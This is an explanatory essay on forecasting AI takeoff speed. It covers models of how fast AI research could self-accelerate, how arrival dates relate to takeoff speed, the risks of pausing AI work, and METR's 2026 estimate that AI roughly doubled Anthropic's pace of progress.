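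The 250-fold figure depends on a small survey. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was 3.25 times for skill at choosing and interpreting experiments alone. A Superintelligent AI Researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between the median and best employee, which multiplies the speed-up by about ten.

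#### The objection from bottlenecks

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that the forecast's estimates of how long humans would take without AI add up to well over a century. By Amdahl's law, any step that AI can't speed up limits how much the whole process can speed up, so fitting a century of research into a year means removing or getting around nearly every such step.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can compensate for a slow step by getting more value from it. Suppose writing code takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. Progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments, because the company would learn more from each piece of code.

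The reply shows that a fixed slow step doesn't have to limit progress, but it doesn't show that AI will choose experiments well enough to produce 250-fold or 2,000-fold speed-ups. If the speed-up stopped rising at 25-fold, the last two gaps would take about four and a half years instead of less than six months. Most of the case for a one-year takeoff therefore depends on how far AI can surpass the best human at choosing experiments.

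Kokotajlo and Lifland also consulted four professional forecasters, who expected somewhat longer gaps. Their combined median for the first gap was 0.55 years. Three of them also forecast the second gap, assuming an SAR in 2027, and their median was one year.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this method with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the whole path from today's AI to superintelligence. The simulation includes growth in computing power, which the *AI 2027* forecast left out. The model uses the same equations throughout, but different parts of them matter most at each stage.

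The first stage ends when an AC can do all of the company's coding. The December version forecast that date mainly by extrapolating the length of coding tasks AI could complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up coders and the other on the leading AI company's revenue. These methods forecast when the AC arrives, and the takeoff forecast begins at that point.

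In the second stage, the company has plenty of coders but a limited number of chips for experiments. Progress increasingly depends on research taste, which includes choosing the right experiments. Suppose a company can run 100 large experiments a month and five lead to useful improvements. If better taste raised that to 20, progress would be four times as fast with the same chips and coders.

How long this stage lasts depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AC's taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. The stage ends with an SAR, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.

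In the third stage, AI does all the research. Faster coding brings less and less benefit because experiments still need computing power, so the fastest takeoffs usually depend on AI improving its own research taste. The AI Futures Project calls a takeoff a *taste-only singularity* if improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research speed-up come sooner than the last.

#### When taste alone is enough

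A taste-only singularity occurs if *m* is greater than *β*. Here, *m* is how many times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^β times as much research effort as the one before.

With the median values from December 2025, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. On fixed hardware, the calculation goes like this:

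- Each doubling of software efficiency makes research taste about 19% better.
- The next doubling takes about 24% more research effort.
- Taste therefore doesn't quite keep up, and each software doubling takes about 5% longer than the last.
- Taste doubles only after about four software doublings. By then the extra 5% has compounded to about 20%, so each doubling of the research speed-up takes 1.2 times as long as the one before.

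That ratio is the model's version of b, which determines whether doublings speed up or slow down. In the median case, taste alone would not cause an explosion, but a modest change in either of the ratio's two numbers would reverse that result. Doublings accelerated in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they accelerated at least as strongly as in the *AI 2027* forecast, where b was about 0.7.

The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change from 0.7 to 1.2 to a new estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. It based that estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures. Anyone who thinks taste is unlike those skills therefore has good reason to doubt the 1.2.

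#### From b to a forecast in years

A value of b above 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because the company keeps adding chips and still gains something from automated coding. The model gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the *AI 2027* median, although b was below 1 in only 17% of simulations. (The match with the 38% for accelerating doublings is a coincidence.) The new model also gave lower odds to extremely slow takeoffs, because growing computing power can carry AI to superintelligence even if the software feedback loop dies out.

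With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%. The model leaves out AI's help with chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy, which Lifland expected to matter more over three years than over one. Companies with vast amounts of AI labour might also switch to kinds of research that need fewer chips.

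These adjustments are reasonable, but they mean the 60% reflects Lifland's judgement much more than the model's output. Kokotajlo made similar adjustments and trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on arrival dates.

#### Adding the time it takes to train a model

The December version of the forecasting model left out the time a company needs to train a new AI model with its latest algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs too likely. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed the forecasting model so that software improvements take effect only after this training.

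This change matters most when progress is fastest. If AI needs four rounds of improvement to get from one milestone to the next, and each round requires a two-month wait for training, the waits could add eight months to the gap. A four-month gap would become a year, while a five-year gap would grow by only about 13%, or less if researchers used the waiting time well.

Training time therefore slowed the model's takeoff forecasts somewhat and ruled out some of the very fastest. Halstead suspected that real AI research has other unavoidable delays that the model misses, so Halstead's own forecast set a minimum of six months from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in a quarter of the simulations. Halstead also shortened some of the longest takeoffs because the model leaves out AI's help with hardware. These corrections have opposite effects, so adopting only one of them will bias the forecast.

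### A simpler model in which people always have something to do

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, presents a model with eight. Thomas Kwa built it in about 15 hours and made several assumptions that tend to slow the progress it predicts. One is that AI never automates all of AI research, however capable it becomes.

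People in this model work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI automates a share *f* of the tasks, people can put 1/(1 − f) times as much labour into each of those that remain. That is twice as much at 50% automation and 100 times as much at 99%. Research output is then:

R = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is human labour and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ measure how much research benefits from more of each. More research improves software, better software raises effective compute, and higher effective compute raises f.

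With values near the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2 and ζ about 0.7. A hundredfold increase in labour on the remaining tasks then raises research output only about 2.5-fold, while a hundredfold increase in computing power raises it about 25-fold. Growth in computing power therefore increases research output more than automation does, as Kwa also found in the simulations.

The model still predicts rapid progress. In the median simulation, AI automates more than 99% of AI research around 2032. By 2035, in most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level and software is at least 1,000 times as efficient. On these assumptions, very powerful AI could arrive within about a decade even without an explosion driven by research taste, and even if AI never fully replaces human researchers.

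Kwa's inputs also imply a range for the gap between 50% and 99% automation. Going from one to the other takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute, depending on how quickly extra capability translates into automation. The model starts with effective compute growing about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the gap would last between just under three years and seven and a half years.

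Kwa treats the model as a forecast of arrival dates, not of takeoff after AI research is automated. The model doesn't include research taste as a separate skill, so it can't show the much faster progress that could follow if AI became far better than people at choosing experiments.

Much can also depend on how a milestone is defined. An SAR must make human researchers unnecessary, which never quite happens in Kwa's model. At 99.9% automation, an official would still be waiting for an SAR, even though research was moving hundreds of times as fast as before. Anyone who uses such a milestone as a trigger for action should set a second trigger based on the pace of progress.

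### How people use these models

Forecasting models can be used to find out which assumption matters most. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post, adapts the AI Futures Model by splitting research taste into the ability to predict whether a result from a small experiment will hold up at full scale and the ability to judge whether a better test score reflects a real improvement. AI can practise the first by running experiments and checking the outcome, but it gets much less reliable feedback on the second.

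In ronbodkin's main scenario, AI improves six times more slowly at the second skill than at the first, and TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If both improve at the faster rate, as the AI Futures Model assumes, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. Changing this number moves the forecast by 20 months, so evidence about it would be very useful. AI companies could collect some by recording how often AI-recommended experiments lead to improvements that users notice.

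In a similar exercise with METR's model, Kwa found that the date of 99% automation depended mainly on how quickly software improvements get harder and how quickly better AI leads to more automation. The relative importance of labour and computing power made little difference, because both were growing fast. Davidson found that takeoff speed depended heavily on how much computing power it takes to train AI that can do everything. Lowering the median requirement 100,000-fold raised Davidson's estimate of the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year from about 25% to about 40%. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where readers can try their own values in Davidson's model.

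People can also use a model to compare policies. Since its August update, which simulates the training of the leading model, the AI Futures Project can estimate what would happen if a government limited the computing power available for AI development. METR's equation gives a rough idea of the effect. With α at 0.2 and ζ at 0.7, halving a company's computing power immediately cuts its research output by about 38%, while halving its human research staff cuts it by only about 13%.

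If those exponents are right, a government could therefore slow research much more by limiting chips than by limiting hiring. The calculation ignores how companies would respond. They might, for instance, move to research that needs fewer chips, one of the effects Lifland had to add by hand.

A model can also help people state exactly what they disagree about. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that their *AI 2027* estimates implied returns to software research (r) of about 4, while Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. They traced much of the difference to how they and Davidson measure progress. Davidson mainly looked at how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an old system. Kokotajlo and Lifland also considered how much more computing power the old algorithms would need to match a new system.

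The second number can be far larger. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would never play as well as the best chess programs even after studying for billions of years. If no amount of computing power would let old algorithms match a new system, the gain from the new algorithms is in a sense infinite. Davidson doubled r to allow for new capabilities, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was not enough. The disagreement is unresolved, but it is now much narrower than one over whether takeoff will be "fast".

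Models also differ in how much software can improve before it reaches a limit. By default, GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, allows a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, while Davidson's model allows a trillionfold gain. A software intelligence explosion would therefore reach that limit much sooner in GATE, even if the two models were otherwise identical.

Better data can settle disagreements about a parameter's value, but not always about a model's structure. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular parameter values, and he expected little evidence either way in the following year.

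In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used an estimate by METR to infer that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In the simulations that matched this figure, the median date for an SAR was February 2027.

This filtering lets forecasters use new evidence without rebuilding the model, but the result's reliability depends on the simulations that remain. Even the most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The February date therefore comes from a small and unusual set of simulations, in which AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecast date moved later.

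## Does an earlier arrival make for a slower takeoff?

The date when advanced AI arrives may affect how fast it takes off. If AI that arrives early tends to take off slowly, delaying it could leave people less time between milestones, when they may need it most. If early AI tends to take off fast, delay looks better, because it could give people more time both before AI arrives and between milestones. Much of the disagreement comes from treating a claim about which dates and speeds tend to go together as a claim about what would happen if someone deliberately changed the date.

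### OpenAI's case for early and slow

Sam Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a statement of OpenAI's strategy, sorted futures into four groups by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that many people at OpenAI thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest combination. An early arrival seemed to make coordination easier, and it seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt. Even so, Altman expected the final stages to go quickly.

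A *compute overhang* is a stock of available computing power that a new AI method could use at once, causing a sudden jump. Suppose an AI that can do all AI research needs 100 chips to match one expert. A company with 50,000 chips could start with the equivalent of 500 experts. If nobody worked out how to build that AI until the company had 5 million chips, it would start with the equivalent of 50,000 experts.

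A late arrival with an equally slow takeoff would be better still, because people would also have more time beforehand. The case for hurrying therefore holds only if waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely and time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it. The second condition is plausible, since researchers could experiment on powerful systems and legislators could respond to things they had seen. If hurrying brings arrival forward by a year and lengthens the takeoff by six months, the gain equals the loss when a month during the takeoff is worth two months before it.

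The 2023 argument about coordination was that only a few companies led the field, all Western and most openly concerned about AI risk, and that a longer wait might bring in more competitors, including Chinese ones. By spring 2026 this had hardly happened. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted only five companies that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs, and judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were leading.

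Even a few competitors may not cooperate, though. A commenter on Altman's statement thought the release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made coordination worse, and suspected that profit was the real motive for hurrying.

### Is there less spare computing power early on?

The answer depends on what counts as spare capacity. If it means chips and factories not yet used for AI, there was more of it in the past. Second Thoughts describes how, before ChatGPT, manufacturers made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch factories to new designs. AI companies drew on that spare capacity, and the world's AI computing power rose 1,000-fold from the beginning of 2022.

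By spring 2026, demand for chips exceeded supply. Rents for four-year-old chips were rising sharply, although they normally fall as chips age. One analyst forecast that AI would take most of the world's production of working memory chips in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Relative to what AI already used, an AGI that arrived in 2022 would have had much more unused industrial capacity to expand into than one that arrives now.

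But a new method could also run on chips that are already in use for something else. An AI company could turn customers away and switch its chips to research within days. Second Thoughts reports that AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. If that continues, capacity will grow about 380-fold in five years. Altman's argument is much stronger if chips already in use are counted. That definition is also more relevant to a sudden jump, because building data centres on spare industrial capacity takes months or years.

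The argument also fits poorly with Altman's own plans. A year after his statement, Fortune's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are playing a game of one upmanship* (2024) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that he wanted $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a project to make more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* objected that someone who wants a small overhang shouldn't try to increase the chip supply so dramatically.

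### When weaker AI helps more

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives a different reason to expect an earlier arrival to come with a slower takeoff. If the effective compute needed for AGI is fixed, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because the weaker systems that precede it do less to speed up AI research.

For example, suppose AGI requires 10,000 times today's effective compute, and researchers without AI help take two years to gain each factor of ten. Suppose also that progress becomes twice as fast once AI can do a useful share of the research.

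| When weaker AI is useful | Takeoff starts | AGI arrives | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for the last factor of ten | Year 6 | Year 7 | 1 year |
| For the last three factors of ten | Year 2 | Year 5 | 3 years |

The slow takeoff starts four years earlier and still finishes two years earlier. This is close to Christiano's point that a smooth takeoff brings powerful AI sooner.

The result can reverse because the amount of computing power AGI needs is uncertain. If AGI needs less, it arrives sooner, and in Davidson's simulations a very short takeoff was also more likely in that case, so an earlier arrival went with a faster takeoff. Davidson's trade-off is sound, but it can't show which combination is more likely without a good estimate of how much computing power AGI needs.

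### Why early may go with fast

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations, fast takeoffs were more common in runs where advanced AI arrived early. In 35% of the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, better research taste alone would make the time for each successive doubling of AI's research speed-up fall more sharply than in the median case of the older *AI 2027* model. The same was true of 17% of all runs.

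The link exists partly because some parameters affect both stages. If automation speeds up research a lot, a company reaches the coding milestone sooner and progresses faster afterwards. The modellers also specified that AI which improves quickly at coding would tend to improve quickly at research taste. That is a reasonable guess, but it makes part of the correlation an assumption rather than a finding.

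Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reaches the same conclusion without a simulation. If each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow, AGI takes longer to arrive and progress beyond it is slower too. The type of feedback loop may also depend on when AGI arrives, because AI will probably take over software research, the fastest loop, before chip design and chip production. An early intelligence explosion would depend mostly on software, while a late one would be more likely to depend on factories. Cotra, in the Planned Obsolescence post on short timelines, also thought that takeoff would probably be slower if AI that can automate science took longer to arrive.

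Kokotajlo helped build the AI Futures Model but doubted this correlation. Part of him thought a late takeoff should be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then. The first method to succeed might also use that power very inefficiently. If it wasted 99%, eliminating the waste would be like having 100 times as many chips.

These views can be reconciled, because AI could arrive late for different reasons. If every step is hard, the steps after AGI will probably be hard as well, and takeoff will be slow. If researchers lack a single crucial idea while data centres keep growing, finding it could set off a very fast takeoff. The overall correlation between arrival date and takeoff speed depends on how likely each kind of delay is.

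The latest forecasts from Lifland and colleagues also suggest that an early arrival and a short gap may well occur together. They only weakly support a general correlation, because they concern one possible future and rely partly on the same model.

### Changing the date on purpose

Even a strong correlation between arrival date and takeoff speed would not show how speeding up or delaying AI changes takeoff. Suppose AI is easy to improve in one world, where AGI arrives in 2028 and takeoff lasts six months. In another world, AI is hard to improve, AGI arrives in 2036, and takeoff lasts four years. The earlier arrival comes with the faster takeoff, but a government in the first world could not get a four-year takeoff by delaying AGI until 2036. AI would still be just as easy to improve, and if companies kept buying chips during the delay, takeoff might last less than six months.

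The same mistake is possible in the other direction. In the example based on Davidson's trade-off, the slow takeoff comes early because weaker AI is useful for research. Buying more chips would bring AGI forward, but it would not make AI useful at an earlier stage of progress towards AGI.

An earlier start doesn't necessarily make takeoff slower, because the end can come earlier too. If extra chips bring the start forward by two years and the end forward by three, takeoff is a year shorter. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* considered the idea that anything that speeds up AI now makes takeoff slower. That would be true if takeoff had a fixed end date, such as 29 August 2047, because starting earlier would then make it longer.

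### How a pause could backfire

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* tries to calculate what deliberate changes would do. It measures capability as a sum:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Investment here means spending on training, and hardware efficiency means computing power per dollar. Takeoff starts when capability reaches a fixed level. Each of the three inputs has a fixed reserve of possible improvement, which the post calls an overhang. If one input has contributed less by the start of takeoff, the others must have contributed more, so nobody can shrink all three reserves at once.

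The software reserve matters most because it is the largest and AI can use it up fastest, without waiting for factories or construction. If a pause stops software research while investment and hardware continue to grow, companies reach the threshold with more software improvements left to make. Extra early investment has a similar effect because it brings takeoff forward to a time when researchers have made less progress on software.

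Larger investments also leave companies with larger supercomputers, which can run more AI researchers as soon as training ends. The steps are:

- A hundredfold increase in investment goes into a model ten times as large and ten times as much training data.
- The supercomputer can then run about ten times as many copies of the larger model.
- Copies think alike, so the post assumes that research output grows with the square root of their number.
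- Research speed therefore rises with the fourth root of investment. It takes 10,000 times the investment to make research ten times as fast.

The post then supposes that companies use up the investment reserve three times as fast before takeoff. The peak speed of takeoff rises from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year without the extra copies, and from 24 to 52 with them.

The post calls these figures "much more illustrative than predictive", and several of its inputs are arbitrary. The figures also measure the peak speed of takeoff rather than its length, and doubling the peak speed need not halve the length. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Raising the level of investment in Davidson's model had a similar result, though the post says this doesn't prove its own model right.

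Even the direction of the effect depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI is far off, spending will reach its maximum before takeoff whether or not companies start early, so early investment leaves the peak speed unchanged and gives people longer to study capable systems. A reply to the post adds that the investment reserve isn't fixed, because the world's spending on AI chips keeps growing. Companies that hold back today may therefore leave room for a larger jump in spending later, which makes early investment look better than it does in the model.

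The post favours work on software efficiency, especially "scaffolding", the programs around a model that help it do longer tasks. Elaborate scaffolding might let a company run ten expensive AI researchers in 2029 instead of waiting to run 10,000 cheap ones in 2030. Progress in the first year of automated research would then be much slower. Companies have since built a lot of scaffolding for commercial reasons. The coding agents that Second Thoughts describes split large projects into tasks a model can handle, and they use so much computing power that they are a main cause of the chip shortage.

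Despite its title, the post is not a general argument against pausing. It leaves out the safety research that people could do during a pause, and it states that it isn't an argument for bringing AGI forward. The effect of a pause depends heavily on what keeps growing during it. The table applies this reasoning to four simple cases.

| What a pause stops | What keeps growing | Likely effect on a later takeoff |
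|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips and better algorithms | Faster, because the next large run can use both at once |
| Software research | Chips | Faster, because more software improvements remain and companies can run more AI researchers |
| The supply of AI chips | Software efficiency | Slower, because fewer software improvements remain and companies can run fewer AI researchers |
| All three | Very little | Similar speed, but later |

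A pause on training runs alone could still be worthwhile if people used the time well or if companies had to return to full speed gradually. A pause on everything avoids the overhang problem, but it is harder to enforce because inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as data centres and chip factories.

### Which arrival dates to prepare for

If AI that arrives early will probably take off fast, people who want to reduce the risks might focus on early arrivals, when the danger is greater and fewer people have prepared. Forethought tests this idea by comparing three dates for the full automation of AI research.

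| End of | Assumed takeoff | The world at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Fast and mostly driven by software | Much like early 2026, with little time to use AI workers before superintelligence |
| 2035 | Probably slower | Institutions have had a decade to get used to AI, and China may be in the lead |
| 2045 | Probably slower still | AI is part of everyday life, China and the US are about equally likely to lead, and people may have human-level AI workers for some time |

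Forethought uses "leverage" to mean how much good someone can do if advanced AI arrives on a given date. For work to prevent an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Two people separately estimated the second factor, and both found the future worth most with a 2035 arrival, about 30% to 50% more than with a 2027 arrival. The main problem with 2027 was extreme concentration of power, and with 2045 it was greater influence for authoritarian governments.

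Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this. It advises funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because spending tens of billions of dollars well takes time, and a slower takeoff might let them hire large numbers of AI researchers. For people trying to improve a future without an AI takeover, for instance by preventing coups, it tentatively recommends focusing on scenarios around 2045.

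This advice depends partly on the assumed link between timing and speed. One of the two estimates put the risk of a coup in the US, if the US dominates, at 22% for 2027, 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045, partly because a slow takeoff gives some protection. If Kokotajlo's doubt is justified and late takeoffs are the fastest, a late arrival would not bring that protection or the long period with human-level AI workers, but it would still leave extra years for research and institutional preparation.

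The two forecasters also said they might have ranked 2027 highest if they had made their estimates on a different day. Leverage also leaves out how likely each date is. If 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, a researcher who could reduce risk equally in both should prepare for 2027, even if the future is worth 50% more in the 2035 scenario. But some work for later dates has to start now, because students need years to become researchers and candidates for junior offices need years to reach senior ones.

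## How fast is AI progress accelerating now?

Forecasts of takeoff speed depend on how much AI already helps with AI research, which people measure in two ways. *Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers or engineers work with AI assistance. The *pace of progress* is the rate at which AI capabilities improve, expressed as a multiple of an earlier rate. The pace of progress rises much less than labour uplift because an AI company also needs chips for experiments and training, and speeding up its researchers doesn't give it more chips.

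For most of 2026, outsiders had to rely on what AI companies chose to publish for either figure. In November, METR published an outside estimate for one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, staffing data, training compute, and test results for released and unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the team used only records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

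Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as making a program pass its tests, has a clear goal and a result that software or another AI model can grade.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), except the figure for all developers, which Lorica reports.

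| What METR estimated | Pace compared with before | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, using all the evidence | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| Anthropic's progress on AECI | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 in the main analysis, 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods |
| The same analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | |

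At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made progress in one year that would previously have taken almost two. But the range of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different choices of method, such as how to model the difficulty of the tasks. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the old pace.

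METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the comparison with them may be misleading instead.

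Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the explanation that its scores jumped once, when it introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise rose at the usual rate. The public models alone leave that explanation open. The distinction matters because only a steeper trend would keep adding to the gains. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at about 1.6 times the earlier rate fitted quite well.

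### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can check the AECI analysis, but they have to trust METR's judgement that the full evidence points to a figure near 2 rather than 1.3.

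METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

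The study did correct one public impression. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2, which an official could easily have taken to mean 1.3. Brinsa describes a private version in which the central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated from one of its figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR judged the public report to have understated the acceleration.

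### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. At that share, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

The 80% figure is a subjective estimate. METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

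nostalgebraist offers a sceptical explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. Since each company had one speed-up, nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's needs a new explanation. Anthropic may have got the same gain from reasoning training a year later.

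Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this account some support. Progress had sped up on three of the four industry-wide measures it examined, and the best explanation was that reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The sceptical account would also help explain METR's figure of 1.4. Adding a rival's models to the data shrank the measured acceleration, as we would expect if Anthropic had merely caught up with a pace that the rival had already reached.

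METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is compatible with much of this. The disagreement is mainly about why progress was still fast in October 2026. OpenAI's faster trend also continued in a roughly straight line after 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research, so a fast trend that lasts a year doesn't prove that AI is sustaining it. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking otherwise.

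### Why doubling progress takes about ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the labour uplift at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Suppose training compute and the efficiency of algorithms both used to triple each year, so that effective compute, the product of the two, grew ninefold. Progress at twice that speed means two ninefold increases in a year, or 81-fold growth. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is three triplings instead of one, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. The required speed-up would be smaller if algorithms had originally contributed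 more than training compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, partly because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of each:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling research output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

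Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose a company used to need 50% more labour each year to keep progress steady, and hired accordingly. If its algorithms then improve as much in one year as they used to in two, it needs 50% more labour than it has hired, and AI has to make up the difference. An uplift of six would have to rise to nine to maintain the same pace. After several months of faster progress, Cotra's range of four to nine becomes roughly ten.

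Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from hiring ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way.

The result is sensitive to METR's headline figure, which is uncertain. The table repeats the first two steps of the calculation for different overall speeds, assuming that chips and algorithms had contributed equally to progress. It leaves out the extra labour needed as ideas get harder to find.

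| Overall pace of progress | Pace of algorithmic progress needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |

How much labour contributes relative to experiments matters even more. The middle values in Kwa's simpler model give labour an exponent of only 0.2, so tripling research output would take 243 times the labour. It is hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers already work 243 times as fast. If AI did double the pace, either labour matters more than those values imply or AI also gets more out of each experiment, for example by choosing better ones.

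In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's answer. METR gave the polls little weight because people had voted with emoji reactions after hardly any deliberation. The polls only weakly support the figure of ten, but the calculation shows why staff could report a twelvefold speedup while the company's models improved only twice as fast.

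By the same arithmetic, the next doubling of the pace looks much harder than the last. Going from twice the old pace to four times takes more than five times the labour uplift, even before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. AI might still provide that uplift, since software can improve quickly and a company can run many copies of it.

### How much research companies say AI does

Anthropic reported in September that its AI, Claude, "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites this figure and one from OpenAI. The top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

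Neither of these striking increases directly measures faster progress. The OpenAI figure measures the resources the company put into research, not the results, and heavy users may have run many agents on work of little value. The Anthropic figure doesn't measure how hard the work was. METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it could soon do so.

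A share of 26% is also too small to produce a tenfold uplift by itself. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Most of a tenfold uplift would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolating AI's share of the work is risky because companies usually automate the easiest work first. That share rose quickly from under 1% to 26%, but the last quarter of the work could take much longer to automate than the first.

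Measures of code output have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

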